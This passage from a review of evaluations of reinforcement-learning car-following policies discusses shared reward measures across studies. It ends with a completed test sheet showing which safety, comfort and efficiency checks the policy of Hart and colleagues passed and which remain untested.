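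The choices are similar partly because researchers reuse each other's rewards. Shi and colleagues adopted Zhu and colleagues' formulas for TTC, headway and jerk. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) still builds on the same three measures and headway curve. Its policy chooses a whole-number acceleration once per second, so every change of acceleration gives a jerk of at least 1 m/s³. Sharing measures makes studies easier to compare, but it also means they miss the same cases, such as full braking by the leader.

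These nine studies do not come from a systematic review. Most are academic and describe their tests in detail, and the set does not include manufacturers' internal tests. A full literature search could change the proportions.

### A completed sheet for the policy of Hart and colleagues

In the sheet below, "passed" means the policy met a clear requirement in a suitable test. "With reservations" means the result was good but the test covered too little or left out an important number.

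| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to a standing car | Braked at about 2 m/s² and stopped about 2 m behind it | Passed |
| Full braking by the leader | No collision, peak braking about 5 m/s², one speed and one gap | Passed with reservations |
| Recorded leaders | No collision behind 15 leaders, lowest TTC 1.99 s | Passed with reservations |
| Cut-in and cut-out | – | Not tested |
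| Speeds above 60 km/h | – | Not tested |
| Effect on the vehicle behind in an emergency | – | Not tested |
| Jerk in normal driving | Within ±1.5 m/s³ in the scripted run | Passed |
| Desired speed | Reached and held 15 m/s, remaining error not given, no start above 15 m/s | Passed with reservations |
| Intended time gap | Approximately kept by all three versions behind a recorded leader | Passed |
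| Line of vehicles | Acceleration variance fell along five followers, slow swings not tested separately | Passed with reservations |
| Flow through a bottleneck | – | Not tested |
| Delay, lag, slope, load and sensor errors | – | Not tested |
| Several training seeds | – | Not tested |
| Real vehicle | – | Not tested |

The policy has not failed any test, but it has not passed the safety gate because it has not been tested on all the cut-ins and emergency stops the gate requires. Its comfort and efficiency results therefore cannot yet be used to choose between it and the IDM. The missing tests can be run on the existing network, but checking whether the method works reliably would require training several more.
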